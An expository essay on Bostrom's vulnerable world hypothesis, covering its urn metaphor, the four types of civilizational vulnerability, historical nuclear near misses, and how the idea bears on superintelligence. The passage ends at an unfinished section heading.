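# The vulnerable world hypothesis and whether it holds for superintelligence

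## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly the claim that if people keep inventing, they will eventually reach some capability that almost certainly wrecks civilization, unless by then the world polices individuals and restrains states far more effectively than it does now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and defined it precisely enough to debate in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

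### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people cannot put it back once they have drawn it. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial. Others are shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or both good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they draw.

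Bostrom counts machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technology. Even on that broad definition, he finds no human civilization that its own inventions destroyed, except perhaps a few local populations, such as the Easter Islanders, who may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests. But he suggests that for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, European ocean travel could count as a black ball that somebody else drew.

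Bostrom admits that the urn image has limits. In the simple version, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, whereas real inventors often have some idea of what they are about to find. Some inventions also lead to others, and some are impossible until earlier ones have been made. Bostrom replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors jostling to reach into the urn, which makes one prospector's restraint much less effective.

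### Easy nukes

An obvious candidate for a black ball is a technology that makes enormous destruction easy. Bostrom illustrates this by retelling the history of the atomic bomb with one fact of physics changed.

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. It later turned out that nobody can build a bomb without kilograms of fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that producing either one takes a large and costly industrial effort. Partly for that reason, and partly because of treaties, only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had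 one.

Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. What could Szilard have done about it?

He could have tried to keep it secret. But other physicists would eventually have the same idea, and he would need to persuade them not to publish. Explaining why would spread the secret, but few would listen without an explanation. (The real Szilard did ask colleagues to hold back their work on fission, with partial success.) Meanwhile, physics would advance until any inventive student could reach an insight that took a genius in 1933.

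Szilard could have gone to the government. The real Szilard recruited Einstein, and their letter to President Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project. In the altered history, they ask for a ban on nuclear physics, and Roosevelt somehow gets it past Congress and the courts. The government then has to close university physics departments without saying why. The dismissed physicists try to guess the reason, and some guess right. Then someone reveals it, perhaps to impress a friend, or perhaps because he thinks the ban is a mistake and the public ought to know. If 300 people know the secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Those figures are only illustrative, but Bostrom makes the general point that as the number of people who could act alone grows, the probability that one of them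 will act approaches certainty. Even an American ban that held completely would not stop physicists in other countries.

The remaining option is to confiscate the ingredients, and governments would probably find the will to do so after a few cities had been destroyed. They could not confiscate all metal, because civilization depends on it. They could close the glass factories and collect window panes, but broken glass would remain scattered around for years, and people would hide batteries before the police arrived. Bostrom imagines on-the-spot executions for possession, well-paid informers and frequent raids on private homes, with people still abandoning the cities. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with home-made nuclear weapons until society has collapsed too far for anyone to build more. The knowledge survives, and people can use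 it again once they relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

None of this is evidence that such a technology exists. But when Szilard took his walk in 1933, he could not have known how hard a bomb would be to make, and if it had been easy, no institution of the time could have coped. People were protected by luck, because fissile material happens to be difficult to produce.

### The exact claim

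Bostrom first describes the hypothesis as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. His more careful, formal version is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

The hypothesis is worded more broadly than the urn metaphor suggests. A "set" of capabilities can include several inventions, so two grey balls might together make devastation extremely likely even if neither would alone. The hypothesis also has no deadline, so a century without catastrophe would not refute it, and no probability is given for "extremely likely".

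Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes it by three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Murders still happen in well-run countries that try hard to prevent them, but societies survive because one murderer can do only limited harm.

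Global governance is also limited, in that the world has no dependable way to solve problems that require all countries to act together, especially where vital security interests are involved. Countries do sometimes succeed, and Bostrom's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. He contrasts it with the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real and could have saved enormous sums by disarming, but decades of effort produced only limited cuts.

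The remaining feature is a wide and recognizably human spread of motives. Many people and governments act to a substantial degree for money, power, status or convenience. A very few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual. He thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, which is more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion. Most of them can do only local harm today, so their number hardly matters, but it would matter a great deal if they could all make bombs out of window glass.

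Bostrom calls the condition "semi-anarchic" because anarchy, in his sense, comes in degrees. Scholars of international relations generally use the word for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom includes this meaning but adds that even a competent state cannot fully control what its own residents do.

The three features of the default condition largely keep the definition from being circular. They describe the world independently of any particular disaster, so the hypothesis makes a substantive prediction that some future technology will devastate a world with weak policing, weak global governance and the usual mix of human motives. Without them, moving "far enough" out of the default condition could just mean doing whatever it takes to avoid devastation, and the hypothesis would amount to saying that disaster will come unless something prevents it. How far each feature would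 have to change remains vague, and Bostrom says it depends on the technology.

### How bad is devastation?

Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression would not have qualified, because estimates of the drop in world output go no higher than 15 per cent, and economies soon made up most of the loss.

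These events would be terrible, but people would survive them and might well rebuild. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the consequences of leaving the world order alone would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to changing it drastically. Consequences can be that bad without causing extinction. Someone who dislikes government surveillance might still accept much more of it if the alternative were the periodic destruction of whole regions.

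Bostrom also defines a stronger version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe. This means either the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its future potential. A person can accept the ordinary hypothesis and reject this one if they think, for instance, that engineered pandemics will kill billions but not everybody. In principle, the existential version could also be true while the ordinary one is false, because Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and a world could stagnate permanently without anyone dying of it or GDP falling. Arguments about superintelligence often concern extinction or a permanent loss of human control, so it matters which version a given argument supports.

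### A conditional, not a prophecy

The hypothesis joins a technology to a world order. Written as a probability, it is the claim that for some reachable set of capabilities

P(devastation | people acquire the capabilities and the default condition persists) ≈ 1.

The hypothesis can be true even if devastation is improbable. If it is true, and there is a one-in-five chance that the dangerous capabilities arrive while the world is still in its default condition, then the chance of devastation by this route is also about one in five. The hypothesis does not include an estimate of that chance, and a pessimist about politics would put it higher.

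Bostrom thinks it would be bad news if the hypothesis were true, but he does not claim that civilization would be doomed. Humanity might hold back the technology, change what people want, or strengthen policing and global governance, although he thinks the first two offer only limited help. A vulnerability can also end if somebody invents an affordable protection. Where no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable for as long as the default condition and knowledge of the technology last.

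The conditional form also means that whether an invention is a black ball depends partly on the world in which it appears. The same invention might devastate a world of rival states with open laboratories but be only a nuisance in a world with reliable inspections.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says that arguing for it is not a primary purpose of his paper. But he thinks it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

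### Forerunners

EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cites a 1945 speech by Bertrand Russell as an early expression of the idea, but notes that versions before Bostrom's lacked a precise definition. Russell spoke in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima. According to Hansard (1945), the record of parliamentary debates, he asked whether it is "possible for a scientific society to continue to exist" or whether it must inevitably destroy itself. He distrusted paper prohibitions on the bomb because he thought nobody could enforce them and a state that was really thinking of war would lose more by obeying than by cheating. He wanted an international body to be the sole holder of atomic energy and to be strong enough to fight a great power.

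Ten years later the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, extended the worry from the bomb to technology in general. He argued that industrial societies had always expanded over more territory to relieve the tensions new technology created, and that they were now running out of territory. The later part of his essay, which appears in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), makes a deeper argument against bans than Russell's. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that trying to separate them would probably fail within a decade. A ban would also have to be enforced everywhere, and he thought an authority capable of that could exist only if nations had already settled their differences.

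Von Neumann would probably not have liked Bostrom's urn metaphor, because he located the danger in technological power itself and explicitly not in the perverse destructiveness of one particular invention. He also doubted that there was any general cure, and recommended patience and good day-to-day judgement. Bostrom thinks a general remedy exists in principle, but that it would have drawbacks. Russell and von Neumann wrote mainly about states and their wars, while Bostrom also considers a lone individual who could cause mass destruction with a battery and other simple materials.

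### Where superintelligence comes in

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Even a perfectly aligned system can be dangerous, because it would help a user from the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom's paper says little about superintelligence, and it presents AI as both a threat and a safeguard. He lists AI among the technologies that might one day give states a strong incentive to attack. In a note, he describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or give up the lead to someone more reckless. But his picture of effective policing also relies heavily on AI, which interprets the surveillance feeds. His definition fits superintelligence awkwardly, because the default condition assumes a recognizably human range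 of motives, and a superintelligence's own goals might fall well outside that range.

Whether the hypothesis is true of any technology is therefore a separate question from whether it applies to superintelligence. It could be false of every technology, because protection might generally keep up with destruction. It could also be true because of biotechnology alone and have no bearing on AI. Superintelligence could be a black ball itself, greatly speed up the invention of other technologies, or make it safe to keep inventing them.

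The last question is how much of the danger comes from conditions in the world and how much from the system itself. If a superintelligence would be disastrous only in a world of careless rivals or poor defences, changing those conditions could make it safe. If it would be disastrous whatever the conditions, better institutions could help only by stopping people from building it until someone knew how to build a different kind.

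## Four ways a technology could devastate civilization

The vulnerable world hypothesis leaves open how a technology would devastate civilization, but Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four types, according to who would do the damage and why. A lone fanatic with a home-made bomb would be an example of type 1. Types 2a and 2b both involve people or governments responding to ordinary incentives. Type 2a includes two sensible governments that fear each other, and type 2b includes several billion people going about their daily business. In type 0, nobody means any harm, but a careful scientist, for example, could cause the devastation by mistake.

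The types matter mainly because a measure that prevents one kind of devastation may do nothing about another.

### Type-1: easy destruction

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly use it to devastate civilization. The window-glass bomb is an example. Hundreds of people acting independently could each destroy one city, though any one of them would struggle to bomb hundreds of cities before the police caught him. Bostrom mentions ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions and curiosity as possible motives, and he expects the idea to occur to many more people once somebody has done it.

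The easier an attack is, the less destructive each one has to be to devastate civilization. In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the world is clearly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks civilization might survive that. Most cities would probably escape destruction, although a well-funded terrorist group, such as Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001, would become a much greater threat. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same amount of work produces a germ that can kill billions after a single release. He expects civilization to last only a few years in that world, because only one group has to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get biological weapons.

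Rough arithmetic shows how much these scenarios differ in the number of people they require. With the germ, five people are enough to devastate civilization. For the bombs, suppose that the apocalyptic residual is one person in a million, or 8,000 people. If each hydrogen bomb kills a million people, it takes 1,200 bombs to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, so 15 per cent of the 8,000 would have to succeed. If each of the weaker bombs kills 50,000, it takes 24,000 bombs. Even if all 8,000 people joined teams of five and each team made one bomb a year, they would need 15 years. The world economy would probably collapse much sooner, which also counts as devastation, but the police would have had time to notice.

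The 8,000 would-be destroyers matter only if they can get hold of the technology. Suppose that a dangerous technique at first requires skills that only 100,000 biologists have. At one in a million, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any of those biologists is a would-be destroyer. Screening laboratory staff could reduce the chance further, and Bostrom thinks this might provide several years to prepare a more lasting solution. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to vet their employees, but a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules. The rules also mostly protect samples of microbes, while the greater danger increasingly comes from information. Screening biologists no longer helps once the technique is easy enough for anyone to use.

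### Why halving the apocalyptic residual helps so little

An alternative is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization, perhaps through better psychiatric care or efforts against extremism. Even if this were extraordinarily successful and halved the apocalyptic residual from 8,000 people to 4,000, Bostrom estimates that the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent.

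Halving the number of remaining attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents devastation only if it takes more than 4,000 attackers and no more than 8,000 to cause it. If ten are enough, the remaining 4,000 can still cause it, and if it takes 50,000, even 8,000 were too few.

Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a future technology would require. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. His argument is that a technology that lets an average person kill a million people might, for all anyone knows, let him kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. Let K be the number of attackers it takes, spread in this way over d orders of magnitude starting from K₀, and let N be the size of the residual. Devastation follows if K is no larger than N. As long as N lies inside the range,

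P(devastation) = (log₁₀ N − log₁₀ K₀) / d.

Halving N subtracts log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, from the top of the fraction, so the probability falls by 0.30/d. That is about 10 percentage points if the range covers three orders of magnitude and about 5 if it covers six. For example, if K could be anything from one to one million, a residual of 8,000 gives a 65 per cent chance of devastation and a residual of 4,000 gives 60 per cent. Bostrom may have meant percentages of the risk instead of percentage points, but the difference is small, since a fall from 65 to 60 per cent cuts the risk by about 8 per cent.

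This result depends heavily on not knowing K. If people knew that a technology would take about 6,000 attackers to devastate civilization, halving the residual would be an excellent policy. Halving it would also save a great many lives when the attacks fall short of devastation, because half as many attackers would destroy roughly half as many cities.

The formula also shows that imperfect policing would leave much of the risk in place. In the same example, police who stopped half of all attackers would lower the risk by the same 5 points, from 65 per cent to 60. Stopping nine in ten would lower it to 48 per cent, and stopping 999 in 1,000 would lower it to 15. Bostrom therefore wants policing to be extremely reliable and thinks threats of punishment are inadequate, since somebody willing to die in the attack will not worry much about prison. Governments might be able to prevent attacks earlier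 by removing a necessary ingredient, but only if it is scarce or the economy can do without it.

### Type-2a: safe first strike

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have a strong incentive to do so. Their motives are ones that most governments would have in their place, such as the wish to avoid being destroyed by someone else. The danger depends on such motives being common, because if only one ruler in a million would ever launch a nuclear attack, a handful of nuclear states would pose little risk.

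Bostrom takes his example from the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Missile submarines mattered most, because people generally thought it practically impossible to find and sink them all at once. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Other ways of guaranteeing retaliation had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept bombers in the air around the clock, which was very expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Either side could also build many hardened missile silos, but a country with enough missiles to be sure of retaliating might also have enough to destroy its rival's missiles on the ground.

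In the "safe first strike" scenario, a country that attacks first with nuclear weapons survives more or less unscathed, or at least believes that it will. Submarines are easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile than in reality, so one explosion destroys others over a wider area. Missile launches are very hard to detect, so a country cannot fire back while the attack is still on its way.

The invented payoffs below illustrate the change in incentives for two rival states that each choose whether to wait or strike. A payoff of 0 means peace, and −100 means the state receiving it is destroyed.

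| What happens | Payoff to the state if both sides can retaliate | Payoff to the state if neither side can |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| The state strikes and its rival waits | −100 | −10 |
| The state waits and its rival strikes | −100 | −100 |
| Both strike | −100 | −60 |

When both sides can retaliate, striking never leaves a state better off than waiting. When neither can, a successful first strike still harms the attacker (−10 in the table), because fallout would drift and world trade would collapse, so a state that was sure its rival was peaceful would prefer to wait. But if p is the probability that the rival is about to attack, the expected payoff is −100p for waiting and −10(1 − p) − 60p for striking, which makes striking the better choice once p is above 0.2. The rival can make the same calculation, and knowing that a 20 per cent suspicion would be enough to provoke an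 attack on it gives it good reason to be suspicious too. Two governments that both want peace could therefore end up at war.

A technology could make matters worse by making aggression profitable. Some international relations scholars think that conquest has become less profitable since industrial economies gave way to post-industrial ones, and that this has helped keep the peace. Bostrom imagines automated manufacturing or a new energy technology making physical resources valuable again. If a successful first strike were worth +5 instead of −10, striking would be better whatever the rival did. A state would then want to attack even a rival it knew to be harmless, so trust would no longer be enough to prevent war.

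The real Cold War may have been closer to "safe first strike" than people realized. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. If he was right, the United States had less reason to hold back, but it still did not attack. This is consistent with the idea that the ability to strike safely is most dangerous when combined with fear or greed.

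How much luck was involved remains in dispute. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a list of near misses, that the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war was below 50 per cent. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. But the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. Treating each state as a single cautious player is also too simple. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

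Changing what people want is more promising here than against Type-1 vulnerabilities, because so few people would have to change. Bostrom notes that nobody would worry much about a safe first strike if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. A dependable solution would require an authority above states that could order them to dismantle the weapons and carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary. Watching private citizens more closely would not help much and might do harm, because the bloodiest wars in history have depended on modern states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own populations.

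### Type-2b: worse global warming

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a very large number of people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is an exaggerated version of climate change. The 2014 projections he cites typically implied 3 to 4.5°C of warming over the century if governments took no significant action. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, people would have faced 15 or 20°C. The problem would also have been worse if fossil fuels had been cheaper and more plentiful, or if warming had been unnoticeable for a long time and then jumped suddenly.

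If the climate were that sensitive to carbon dioxide, complex life, including humans, might never have evolved, because the gas was about ten times more concentrated in the Cambrian period than it is today. Bostrom therefore offers a more realistic example. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are also powerful greenhouse gases. Industry might have found far more uses for them than it did, and their effect on the climate might have built up for decades before anyone noticed.

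Bostrom imagines an action that is available to almost everybody and saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income. If half the world's population takes it, civilization is devastated. He thinks a small saving would tempt that many people, perhaps less than 1 per cent of a year's income, which is less than $200 for somebody who earns $20,000 a year.

People might wreck civilization for $200 each because each would decide only whether to add one four-billionth of the harm required, knowing that the outcome almost certainly does not depend on him. Bostrom supports his low figure by pointing out how little most people give to global charities. He acknowledges that this comparison might mislead, because many people feel worse about contributing to a disaster than about failing to prevent one. They might give up considerably more than 1 per cent to avoid contributing. Nobody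 has measured X, and its true value would depend on the action.

Suppose a great moral improvement doubled X from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. This would avert the disaster only if the action saved people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income. If it saved them 5 per cent, most people would still take the action. The arithmetic is the same as for the apocalyptic residual. If the possible saving is log-uniform between 0.1 and 100 per cent of income, a range of three orders of magnitude, doubling X lowers the chance of devastation by 10 percentage points, from about 67 per cent to 57 per cent.

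Type-2b vulnerabilities are easier to police than Type-1 vulnerabilities. A government has to catch practically every bomber to stop city-destroying bombs, but it can miss a few polluters and still limit emissions. Emissions also take years to build up, so it can punish polluters afterwards, or tax emissions until polluting no longer saves them money. But every country would prefer the others to bear the cost of cutting emissions, so even a government with perfect control over its own citizens might refuse to sign a treaty to limit them.

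Some cases would nevertheless require close surveillance. In Bostrom's "runaway mob" scenario, a mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, and so keeps growing. Most of its members may be ordinary people who joined to save their lives. He suggests that a financial invention, perhaps one built on cryptocurrency, could make organized crime grow in a similar way. Fining participants afterwards would do little if the mob had replaced the police.

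### Type-0: surprising strangelets

A technology could also destroy civilization by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might become hot enough to set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The Trinity test of July 1945 confirmed this. The resulting report is dated 1946, and according to Bostrom it still ended by calling "further work on the subject highly desirable".

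Another calculation underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954 under the name Castle Bravo. Bostrom gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts it at 6 to 7.

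The usual explanation is that the scientists' model left out the contribution of the lithium-7 in the fuel. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes the fuel as 40 per cent lithium-6, with lithium-7 making up the rest. The lithium-7 reacted when neutrons struck it and greatly strengthened the explosion. The same mistake spoiled the prediction for a later test, Castle Romeo, which reached 11 megatons, three times the expected yield. However, exactly how the scientists had miscalculated was still classified when the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) appeared.

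In *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, however, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found that the designers had calculated both a most likely yield and a maximum possible yield, which was as high as 15 megatons. On 18 February, the designers radioed the maximum to the test's scientific leaders, saying that it was "not expected" but that safety plans should allow for it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to keep aircraft and people far enough away for an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

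Kunkle and Ristvet also dispute that the excessive yield caused the test's worst consequence. Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. But Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb with the predicted yield would also have contaminated those islands, because its cloud would have been nearly as large. At a briefing the night before the test, the planners had considered Rongelap atoll and decided that the fallout would not reach it. So their safety planning had allowed for the underestimated yield, and people were hurt because the planners misjudged how far the fallout would travel. The fallout also hit 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September of a liver illness that the National Security Archive says radiation may have aggravated.

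Bostrom asks what would have happened if the mistake had been in the earlier calculation about igniting the atmosphere, and the atmosphere really had been flammable. In this scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", all life on Earth ends in 1945. The more complicated history of Bravo does not weaken the point much, because although Ogle could allow for a larger bomb by moving people further away, no distance would protect them from a burning atmosphere.

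Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as a technology that carries a hidden risk and whose discovery leads by default to devastation nobody intended. He admits that "Castle Bravissimo" is not a very clean example. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they would have worried that Hitler might not, and they might have decided to run the risk rather than let Germany have the only bomb. Destruction would then have been an accident in one sense, but the underlying problem would have been rivalry, which makes this a Type-2a vulnerability in which the harm is a risk that one side imposes on everybody.

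He therefore adds the condition that, in a true Type-0 case, the people in charge would go ahead even if they were coordinated, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the costs. An enforceable treaty would let physicists on both sides wait if they preferred to, but it would not stop an experiment that they all believed was safe.

A cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle accelerator starts a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have examined this possibility and found the chance negligible. But the chance that their analysis contains a mistake is probably much larger than the chance it assigns to disaster. Suppose the analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, that one such analysis in a thousand is badly wrong, and that the risk is one in a thousand if this one is. The total is about

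1/1,000,000,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times the official figure. These numbers are made up, and one in a million is still small. They show only that a very low estimate cannot be more trustworthy than the reasoning behind it. *The Black Hole Case* borrows the Bravo example from the researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg to illustrate this kind of failure, in which a model is incomplete and nobody notices.

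Bostrom expects only limited help from better risk assessment, though it is the natural response. An assessment lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it. Even if the first laboratory to reach a technology is careful enough to stop, a less careful one may reach it a few years later.

### Technologies that fit several types

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Even "surprising strangelets" involves some failed coordination, because the people who fund physics may care more about curiosity or national prestige than the taxpayers who share the risk do. Bostrom also suggests thinking of Type-0 as the extreme case of Type-1, in which the number of malicious people needed to cause devastation is zero.

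A technology can also change type as it spreads. A new germ might begin as a weapon that only a few governments can make, and the danger then is that one of them will have a reason to use it. Ten years later, any competent biologist might be able to make it, including a fanatic. If a single release can kill billions, one country that refuses to monitor its laboratories endangers all the others, even if it refuses for a good reason such as respect for privacy. The world would then need effective policing in every country and some means of making reluctant governments adopt it.

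Bostrom describes a grimmer case in which several regimes each kill a large part of their own population and only together reach the threshold for devastation. He counts this as a special form of Type-2a, although it resembles Type-2b because the harm adds up across several actors. Today a ruler who tried this would usually provoke a revolt and ruin his economy, but he might avoid both if machines did the policing and robots did the work. Bostrom adds that such a ruler would usually have less reason to do it, since his position would already be secure and wealth would be plentiful.

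When a technology fits several types, a remedy for one can leave the others untouched or make them worse. A government that can watch everybody may stop every home-made bomb but also find it easier to mobilize for war. This is a particular problem for superintelligence, which could plausibly fit all four types. Rival developers might agree to stop racing and still destroy civilization if they all wrongly believed their systems were safe.

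## Is the hypothesis true?

The evidence on the vulnerable world hypothesis is indirect, and much of it is consistent with the hypothesis being either true or false. Nobody can point to a black ball to settle the question, and Bostrom's imagined examples do not show that one exists.

### What survival so far proves

Humanity has invented a great many things and civilization is still here, which suggests that black balls are rare or that there are none. A rough calculation shows how much comfort this should give. Suppose that people have drawn n balls without finding a black one, that every draw has the same unknown chance of being black, and that at the outset every value of that chance seemed equally plausible. Laplace's rule of succession then gives

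P(none of the next m balls is black) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If people invent as many things in the future as they have so far, the probability of avoiding a black ball is about one half. If they invent nine times as many, it is about one in ten. Someone who seriously suspected from the start that the urn holds no black balls would arrive at higher probabilities. But the calculation may also be too optimistic, because it treats all inventions alike, and thousands of years of ploughs and looms are a poor guide to the dangers of genetic engineering.

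Survivorship bias also complicates the evidence from history. If an invention had killed everyone in 1950, nobody would now be discussing the hypothesis, so people who look back always find that their own species survived, however risky its past was. Suppose that on one theory half of all possible Cold Wars end in nuclear war, and on another practically none do. Survival would ordinarily favour the second theory by two to one. But if nuclear war always killed everybody, every observer would see survival on either theory, so by this reasoning survival would favour neither. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. In a well-known counterexample from John Leslie, a prisoner who survives a firing squad is surely entitled to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though he could never have observed his own death.

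This dispute matters much less for Bostrom's ordinary hypothesis than for the existential version. An event that kills 15 per cent of people leaves 85 per cent alive to notice it. If half of all possible Cold Wars end that way, about 54 per cent of the people living afterwards (1/1.85) are in a world that escaped, so finding oneself in such a world still favours the safe theory by about 1.85 to one, nearly the full two to one. If the war kills 90 per cent, the ratio drops to 1.1 to one. Past survival is therefore decent evidence against past risks of devastation, but much weaker evidence against past risks of extinction.

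### Was the Cold War lucky?

Bostrom cites a 2013 study by Lundgren, which estimated that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Lundgren worked from near misses, which partly avoids the survivorship problem because survivors can count them. But the estimate still depends on judgments about how close each near miss came to war, so it cannot refute Waltz and Mueller, who think the danger was always slight.

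In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) gives two examples in which he thinks a single person stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. In 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, decided that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. One can conclude that civilization twice depended on one man's temperament. Someone who sides with Waltz and Mueller can reply that both men were part of a system that gave people chances to stop a launch, and that others might have stopped it later if these two had not. But Bostrom notes Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War American presidents had delegated the authority to launch several rungs down the chain of command. Even more officers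 had the physical ability to launch, so there were also many people who might have chosen to do so.

The disagreement has large consequences over longer periods. A 50 per cent chance of war over 45 years equals a constant risk of about 1.5 per cent a year, which would give civilization less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 200 years without one. Existing nuclear weapons would then come close to satisfying the hypothesis, without any new invention. If the risk were one in 10,000 a year, the chance of a war in 200 years would be only 2 per cent. Lundgren's estimate depends too much on judgement to establish the 1.5 per cent figure, but eight decades without a nuclear war are far too few to show that the risk is as low as one in 10,000.

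### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the optimistic rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Roughly, this is the view that people are extremely unlikely ever to develop capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He chose not to define it as the exact opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, and thinks of the two as ends of a continuum. Both could be false, if dangerous capabilities turned out to be neither very likely nor very unlikely. As worded, both could also be true, because Nielsen writes about civilization being extinguished and Bostrom's threshold is much lower. For example, both would be true in a world where some technology was bound to kill two billion people but could never end civilization.

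Nielsen believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and he still takes the evidence for it seriously. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he observes that over the past four centuries science has greatly increased the power of individuals, while violence between people has fallen. A common explanation is that cooperation, empathy and better institutions have more than made up for the extra power. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he recalls the disasters he worried about when he was young. The Montreal Protocol largely dealt with the ozone hole. In the 1970s many people thought population growth would end in calamity, but urbanization, birth control and better food production mostly removed the danger. He concluded that pessimists often assume a problem has no solution because they don't know of one.

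These are good reasons to distrust predictions of doom, but weaker reasons to reject the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is about what would happen if the world order stayed much as it is. The long decline in violence happened while people were inventing courts, police forces and democracies. It partly reflects institutions improving in time, so it doesn't show what the same technology would have done without them. People also had decades to react to the ozone hole and population growth, and could survive early mistakes.

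In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the best sceptical reply is that humanity will keep solving problems as they arise. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of innovations. But it requires problems to arrive slowly enough and start small, and he doubts that they will continue to do so, particularly if superintelligence speeds up discovery.

### Magnesium sand

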